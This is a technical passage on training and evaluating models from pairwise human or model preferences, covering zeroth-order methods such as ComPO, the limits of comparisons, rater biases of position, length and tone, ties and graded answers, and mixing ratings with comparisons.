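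As a result, the method may need a very large number of answers from raters. Zhang and Ying prove that on the order of d⁸H³/ε⁵ answers, ignoring a logarithmic factor, are enough to train a model until its gradient is nearly zero. Here d is the number of parameters, H is the number of steps in each run, and ε is the target for the squared length of the gradient. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies this upper bound by 256, though the number of answers actually needed may be far lower.

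The experiment used a grid of 25 squares, on which an agent took 20 steps to collect rewards. Each move went in the opposite direction 40% of the time. Between updates, a simulated panel of 1,000 people each judged 1,000 pairs of runs, giving a million answers. At four seconds per answer, one person would need 46 days without a break.

Zhang and Ying's agent ended with an average reward of 1.94, compared with 1.80 for an agent trained with a preference predictor, each with a margin of error of 0.09. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains a model on stored comparisons without a predictor, scored −4.13. DPO is derived on the assumption that actions have predictable results, which was not true on this grid. A version of DPO that collected new comparisons during training scored 1.71. With a different response curve, the gap between the first two agents was larger,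 with Zhang and Ying's scoring 2.13 and the predictor-trained one scoring 1.72. The results support the idea on a small problem, but Zhang and Ying acknowledge that the number of human answers it needs may limit its practical use.

### ComPO: votes from stored preferences

*ComPO* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares perturbed models without new human answers. It uses stored data in which a person or a model rater has already chosen between two responses to a prompt. The method perturbs the language model and checks how the probabilities of those two responses change. If the preferred response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, the perturbed model gets a vote of +1. Otherwise it gets −1. (The paper minimizes a cost, so its signs are reversed.) The method then combines the votes as in the comparison loop.

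DPO widens the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. The gap can widen even while the preferred response becomes less likely, and the lost probability may go to a worse response. In one of the researchers' examples, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" sharply increases the probability of "Yes". They suspected that much of this problem comes from pairs whose two responses have similar probabilities, so they used ComPO on those pairs and DPO on the rest.

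Unlike a person's judgment, these probabilities can be differentiated, so an engineer could calculate a direction that raises one and lowers the other without any random perturbations. ComPO's practical advantage is lower memory use. It used about 23 gigabytes per processor for one 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 77 for DPO, although on different hardware.

The convergence proof has a serious gap. It assumes that some hidden function improves exactly when the preferred response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. Suppose a change to the model raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 2 and that of the rejected one by 1. Neither the old model nor the new one counts as better, so the function must have the same value for both. A second change then lowers the two log-probabilities by 1 and 2, which again must leave the function unchanged. But together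 the changes raise the preferred response by 1 and lower the rejected one by 1, so the function must also improve. No function can do both, so the proof doesn't apply to a model that can make these changes.

In practice, ComPO perturbs only the model's last layer, which has about 130 million parameters in Mistral-7B, one of the models the researchers tested. They used 1,600 perturbations per update. In a space that large, the best combination of 1,600 random directions is typically about 89.8° from the true gradient, almost a right angle.

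The researchers also discard the smallest entries of the estimate, assuming that only a few parameters matter. For Mistral-7B, this left 1.18% of the entries. If the estimate were pure noise, about 1.2% would pass the same threshold, so most of the remaining entries were probably noise. Testing random updates of the same size would help show how much the votes contribute.

The benchmark results are mixed. AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to compare a system's responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and its "length-controlled" score corrects for a preference for longer responses. For the instruction-trained version of Mistral-7B, this score was 24.1% with DPO and 26.2% in the best of five runs after adding ComPO. The average of the five runs was 25.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, the result rose from 5.86 to 7.69. On Arena-Hard,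 which has no length correction, the win rate fell from 14.4% to 10.5%, possibly because the responses had become shorter.

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the method. A vote can now depend on the average change over a batch of stored pairs. The model also writes new responses during training, which no person judges. The program uses them to measure how far the model has drifted from its starting point, and takes smaller steps if it has drifted too far. Another addition, replay, reuses batches for which enough perturbations received a vote of +1. The table gives length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2, this time with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

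| Model | DPO | With ComPO | With smaller steps after drift | With replay as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 15.3% | 16.2% | 17.4% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 11.7% | 12.4% | 12.7% | 13.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 38.3% | 40.0% | 42.1% | 42.6% |

Each addition improved the score on all three models, which is more encouraging than the results for Mistral-7B alone. However, these figures don't include the variation between runs, and some of the gains are smaller than the standard deviation in the Mistral experiments.

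ComPO replaces human time with computing time. With 30 processors, 600 perturbations of Mistral-7B took 50 seconds. At that rate, 100 updates with 1,600 perturbations each would take nearly four hours and produce 160,000 votes without new human ratings. But these votes depend on old judgments of fixed responses, so they don't measure whether people would like what the model writes after training.

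## What a comparison cannot tell the learner

Suppose a faulty screen turns every face green, and neither slider can fix it. The engineer shows the viewer a mirrored pair, and the viewer picks the brighter picture because the faces are slightly easier to make out. The program records the same +1 that it would if both pictures were excellent, and raises the brightness. After a few hundred answers, the picture is as good as the sliders can make it, but the faces are still green, and nothing in the data shows that the screen is broken.

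A rater's choice depends on the difference in value between two versions, so adding 100 points to the value of every setting would leave every answer the same. Comparisons therefore leave the zero point of v unknown, as well as its scale. When the answers approach 50–50 in every direction, the engineer knows that no small change will help much, but every nearby setting may be terrible. The engineer also can't tell when the picture is good enough to stop, and may spend hours adjusting a picture that the viewer would have accepted after ten minutes.

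### Letting the rater reject both

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, add a third answer that rejects every item offered. They give rejection a value of zero and extend the Bradley–Terry model so that the probability of each answer is proportional to e raised to its value. An item is then acceptable if its value is positive and unacceptable if it is negative.

Suppose one pair of pictures has values of −2 and −3 on this scale, and another pair has values of 2 and 1. In an ordinary comparison, the viewer picks the better picture 73% of the time in both pairs. If the viewer can also reject both pictures, they do so 84% of the time for the first pair and 9% for the second.

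However, only 16% of the answers about the bad pair now favor either picture, so the engineer learns the direction of improvement slowly when the system most needs to improve. The engineer can avoid this by asking both which picture is better and whether the better one is acceptable. The instructions for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of people's judgments of language model responses, let annotators answer that neither response is valid only when both have critical errors. Otherwise, annotators must state a preference.

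Rho and Lee use the extra answer to decide when a language model should stop generating responses. A common method generates many responses and returns the one that a preference predictor scores highest, however bad it is. Their method generates responses in small batches, stops as soon as one passes the threshold, and can hand the question to a person if none does. When they tuned it for reliability, it returned 70% fewer unacceptable responses than the common method. The threshold varies with the question, since people accept small errors in a poem that they would reject in a factual answer.

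### One large improvement against several slight ones

Comparisons also leave out how much better one item is. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* gives an example with two language models and three prompts. On one prompt, model A's answer is better by 100 points because it avoids a dangerous medical error that model B makes. On each of the other two, model B's answer is better by 0.2 points. If a rater compares the answers one prompt at a time, B wins two of the three comparisons, although A is better by 99.6 points in total.

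The paper proves that no method can avoid this problem using only such votes. Suppose two models differ on two prompts, and each is better on one of them. One developer cares more about the first prompt, and another about the second. Both agree on which answer is better for each prompt, so they give identical votes, and any method will choose the same model for both developers, which is the wrong model for one of them.

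A smooth rater's mistakes can reveal the size of a difference, but preference datasets typically contain only one comparison of each pair. The researchers therefore had five people judge more than 25,000 pairs of responses and say how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, though no money changed hands. The judges reported that naming an amount made each judgment take roughly 6 to 10% longer. To put the judges on a common scale, the researchers divided each person's amounts by their spread, which also removed any information about who cared more overall.

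In the simplest test, judges chose between two models that differed on only three prompts. A version of DPO that used the amounts favored the right model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. Votes alone were therefore usually enough, but the amounts helped when the two methods disagreed.

The researchers also trained a full language model each way. The table shows how often each model favored the response that people preferred, and its win rate on Arena-Hard.

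| Measure | Votes only | With amounts |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by the amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The model trained with the size of each preference got about as many pairs right as the model trained without it, but did better on the important pairs and worse on style. The method should make that trade-off, but the differences on substance are small and the paper gives no margins of error for them.

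### Is it acceptable to discard strength?

Christiano was content to ignore how strongly raters preferred one output to another in most of the applications he had in mind, because training would still end with outputs that no alternative reliably beats.

This is a good reply when the rater has consistent preferences and the system can improve each output separately. The best answer to a medical question beats every other answer to it, whether by 100 points or by 0.2, so a system that doesn't have to do worse on one question to do better on another will learn the best answer to each.

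Real models have to make such trades because the same parameters affect many answers. During one DPO run in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, the model's loss on 27 of 100 test examples was higher than at the start, even though the overall loss fell. If raters compare models A and B on prompts picked at random, B wins two times in three. B therefore passes Christiano's test despite its dangerous medical advice. His reply is sound for choosing the answer to one question but much weaker for training a model on many questions at once.

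The problem shrinks if the rater compares whole systems. Someone who sees both models answer all three prompts can weigh the medical error against the better style, so their single vote for A reflects how strongly they prefer each answer. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, propose something similar. They point out that a system can win more than half of its comparisons and still be worse because it occasionally fails catastrophically. So they gave people some experience of two story-writing systems and asked how likely they would be to prefer one over the other. The answers matched all five preferences they had expected, mostly for larger models over smaller ones, while average ratings on a five-point scale matched only two.

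Ratings keep some information about strength, but coarse ones can distort it. Suppose a rater rounds fractional values up to the next whole number. One system always produces stories worth 3.0, which are rated 3. Another produces stories worth 2.1 half the time and 3.1 the other half, which are rated 3 and 4. The second system's stories are worth only 2.6 on average, but their average rating is 3.5, so the worse system is rated higher.

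### When a surface feature decides

A rater who sees almost no difference in quality may choose on some other basis, such as which picture catches the eye. Suppose the viewer's favorite brightness is 56. The slope of v is 0.6 per notch at 50 and falls steadily to zero at 56. In a quick side-by-side test, however, the brighter picture seems better than it is by 0.2 points per notch of difference in brightness.

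At a brightness of 50, the slope estimated from the answers is 0.8 instead of 0.6, which does little harm. At 56 the true slope is zero, but the estimate is 0.2 because brighter pictures catch the eye. At 57 the viewer would be happier with a darker picture but still tends to choose the brighter one. The loop settles at 58 instead of 56, and more answers would only make the engineer more certain of the wrong setting.

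*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested how easily such features sway model raters, using four Llama and Qwen models and no human raters. Each model first chose between two responses. The researchers then rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, without changing its facts, and had the model choose again. The choice flipped about 35% of the time. When the same models scored each response separately from 1 to 7, the order flipped only 9% of the time.

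A rater can also avoid flips by giving everything the same score. When responses followed their formatting instructions equally well, the models gave them identical scores 85 to 93% of the time, but declared a tie in only 2 to 7% of comparisons. Insensitivity does not fully explain why the scores were steady, though. When a response broke its formatting instructions but sounded assertive, the models still scored it below the correct response, but they often failed to prefer the correct response when comparing the two directly.

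Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, also studied only model raters, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Each model compared two good responses to each of 29 questions, repeating each comparison 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts on a question differed from its most common verdict. For about a quarter of the questions, more than 20% differed. When the models scored the responses separately on a 10-point scale, the average scores for the two responses typically differed by only 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other.

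Yagubyan concludes that forced choices can turn weak or nonexistent differences into winners. Another possibility is that the comparisons picked up real differences that the scores missed, since the responses scored above 9 on average, which left little room for the scores to differ. The study had no independent judgment of which response was better, so it can't separate these explanations. The models in both studies are well behind the best ones available in late 2026, which may make different mistakes.

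### Order, length and context in human judgments

There is less evidence about position bias in human raters than in model raters. *FiRE* (2026), a study of machine translation, tested its model raters for this bias but not its human annotators, because people might remember a pair when they saw it again in the opposite order.

In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had 94 participants read or listen to two responses, one after the other, and rate each on a slider from 1 to 100. Different people got the same responses in different orders. A response was rated about 2.6 points higher when it came second than when it came first. Longer responses also got higher ratings, and this effect was about 40% larger for text than for speech. Using ratings instead of comparisons therefore does not by itself avoid order and length effects.

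Seeing items together can also affect their scores. In *Contrastive ESA* (2026), people who rated several translations on one screen scored a translation half a point lower, on average, when a stronger one was present. The paper calls this bias very small but consistent. It resembles the contrast effect that Thurstone described for handwriting.

The clearest human evidence on length in a forced choice comes from Yang and colleagues' study, in which lawyers' preference for the excellent answers largely disappeared when the weaker answers were longer. In the original comparisons, where the better answer was almost always longer, it won 64% of the pairs with the smallest differences in length and 66% of those with the largest. Yang and colleagues think the lawyers may have responded more to which answer was longer than to how much longer it was, which would matter for small perturbations.

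If raters do this with very similar versions too, making the perturbation smaller would make the bias worse. Suppose the brighter picture gets a bonus of 0.5 points, however small the difference in brightness. At a brightness of 50, the real difference between a mirrored pair two notches apart is 1.2 points, more than twice the bonus. For a pair 0.2 notches apart, it is 0.12 points, about a quarter of the bonus. The lawyers' data don't test this, because even the group with the smallest differences included answers more than 300 words apart.

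### What randomizing the order removes

Showing the two versions in random order prevents raters' preference for the first or second position from favoring either version on average. It does not prevent brightness, length or tone from influencing their choices, because a version keeps these features in either position.

Random order also doesn't remove the noise that position bias adds. Suppose the viewer picks the first of two equally good pictures 73% of the time. When one picture is better and comes first, the viewer would probably have picked it anyway, and when it comes second, the bias works against it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this makes the average answer about 21% less sensitive to a small difference in value, so the engineer needs about 60% more answers to get the same precision as with an unbiased viewer. If the viewer picks the first picture 88% of the time, the engineer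 needs nearly six times as many answers as with an unbiased viewer.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) measured the effect of position on model raters by having each model judge every pair in both orders. Position decided the answer in 8% to 84% of pairs, depending on the model, with a median of 40%. A model that always picked the first text would appear to have no preference between the texts.

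The order of the possible scores can also affect a rating. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) varied this order for model raters. Balancing the order clearly improved agreement with people in 8 of 12 tests, mainly for models with a strong bias, and never clearly reduced it.

Broukhim and colleagues also note that, with human raters, balancing the order of the options corrects the average but increases disagreement between individuals who saw different orders. This disagreement can look like a difference in taste.

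The random directions in the comparison loop already give some protection against a viewer who favors the first picture. If the program always shows x + hu first, such a viewer gives too many votes to u, but u and −u are equally likely, so the extra votes cancel over many questions. They do not cancel if the engineer tests one slider at a time and always shows the higher setting first.

### Ties and graded answers

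A rater who sees no difference can say so if the engineer allows ties, which count as 0. Under Thurstone's model, if the rater declares a tie for the roughly 46% of nearly equal pairs where their two impressions are closest, the engineer needs about a fifth fewer answers for the same precision, because the ties replace the least informative votes. But if the rater declares a tie 95% of the time and votes only when the difference seems obvious, the engineer needs about two and a half times as many answers as without ties.

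Broukhim and colleagues' participants seem to have used ties sensibly. Their slider ratings of the two responses differed by only 3 or 4 points on average when they declared a tie, but by 42 points for text and 28 for speech when they picked a winner.

A tie can mean different things. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) distinguishes a person who finds a choice trivial from one who finds it important but feels torn. A forced choice records both as if they were certain. A single tie button separates them from people who are certain, but not from each other.

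Graded answers, such as "slightly better" and "much better", add some information about how strongly the rater prefers one item. They also drift less than separate ratings because the rater sees both items, and "equal" is a natural zero. But "much better" may mean different things to two raters, or to the same rater in different weeks.

There are several ways to use or replace grades:

- *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) treats each grade as a range for the difference between two predicted scores, so the predictor has to get both the winner and the approximate gap right.
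- *ResponseRank* (2025) describes methods that ask for a position on a slider or sort items into tiers, but itself infers strength from information that developers already collect.
- *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) asks which of two preferences is stronger, which avoids numbers by comparing the comparisons.

It isn't clear how much grades help in practice. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the developers of the language model Llama 2 trained their preference predictor to score two responses further apart when people's preference was stronger. They dropped this for Llama 3 because the benefit diminished as they scaled up. Most developers reduce graded answers to a winner and a loser.

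Grades probably add little to the comparison loop. In theory, four well-chosen grades could reduce the number of answers needed by about 28% compared with a plain choice, but only if the viewer said "much better" for about a third of nearly equal pairs. Most people would call almost all of those differences slight, so the grades would carry hardly any more information than the choice alone.

### Combining ratings with comparisons

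Ratings can supply the zero point that comparisons lack. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item at the boundary between good and bad, and estimates that item's value along with the values of the real ones. Rho and Lee's option to reject everything works in much the same way. In Fageot and colleagues' simulations, using both ratings and comparisons beat using either alone for the same total effort when the order of the top items mattered most and the program chose which of them to compare.

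Zhao and colleagues used comparisons to order the Chinese paintings in their PPaint dataset and ratings to set the scale. The experts agreed more about the order when they compared paintings, but comparisons alone could not show whether a painting deserved a 2 or a 4. The researchers therefore chose anchors, paintings at different levels whose ratings the experts largely agreed on.

They then estimated the value of every painting with Elo, a system from chess in which the winner of each comparison takes points from the loser. After each pass through the comparisons, they moved the anchors partway towards the values that their ratings implied. Finally, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the anchors and used it to convert all the values to scores between 1 and 5. A painting without reliable ratings could still get a meaningful score from its comparisons with others.

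To check the result, Zhao and colleagues replaced Elo with a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties. The two methods agreed on the better painting in 98.5% of pairs. Without the anchors, the average difference between their scores rose from 0.157 to 0.282 points. The anchors therefore make the scores more consistent between methods, which is partly guaranteed because both methods used the same anchors. This consistency doesn't establish that the scale is right, and Zhao and colleagues describe the scale as one their experts agreed on, not a universal measure of beauty.

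In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) try to find the best few candidates in a large pool, such as job applicants or new product ideas, with a limited budget for evaluations. They start with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, which take little effort and quickly show which candidates are roughly good. A comparison at this stage may be wasted on what turn out to be the two worst candidates. As the field narrows, they gradually shift to comparisons, because ratings can't separate two candidates that both deserve a thumbs-up.

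The program chooses each evaluation by estimating how much it should reduce uncertainty about candidates near the cutoff, relative to its cost. It also uses links between candidates. If A has beaten B and C has beaten D, a win for B over C raises the estimate for A and lowers the estimate for D, although neither took part. In simulations, the method outperformed the few existing alternatives.

The comparison loop starts where Goldberger and Rudi's procedure ends, with candidates that are already close, so comparisons are the natural choice for finding a direction. Ratings are useful there for measuring the overall quality of the candidates. Goldberger and Rudi deliberately give no credit for learning the pool's average quality, because raising every candidate by the same amount doesn't change which are best. But an engineer needs to know that overall level to decide whether to stop adjusting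 the sliders, or to repair the screen. Asking the viewer every few rounds whether the current picture is acceptable would take little effort and would have revealed the green faces on the first day.
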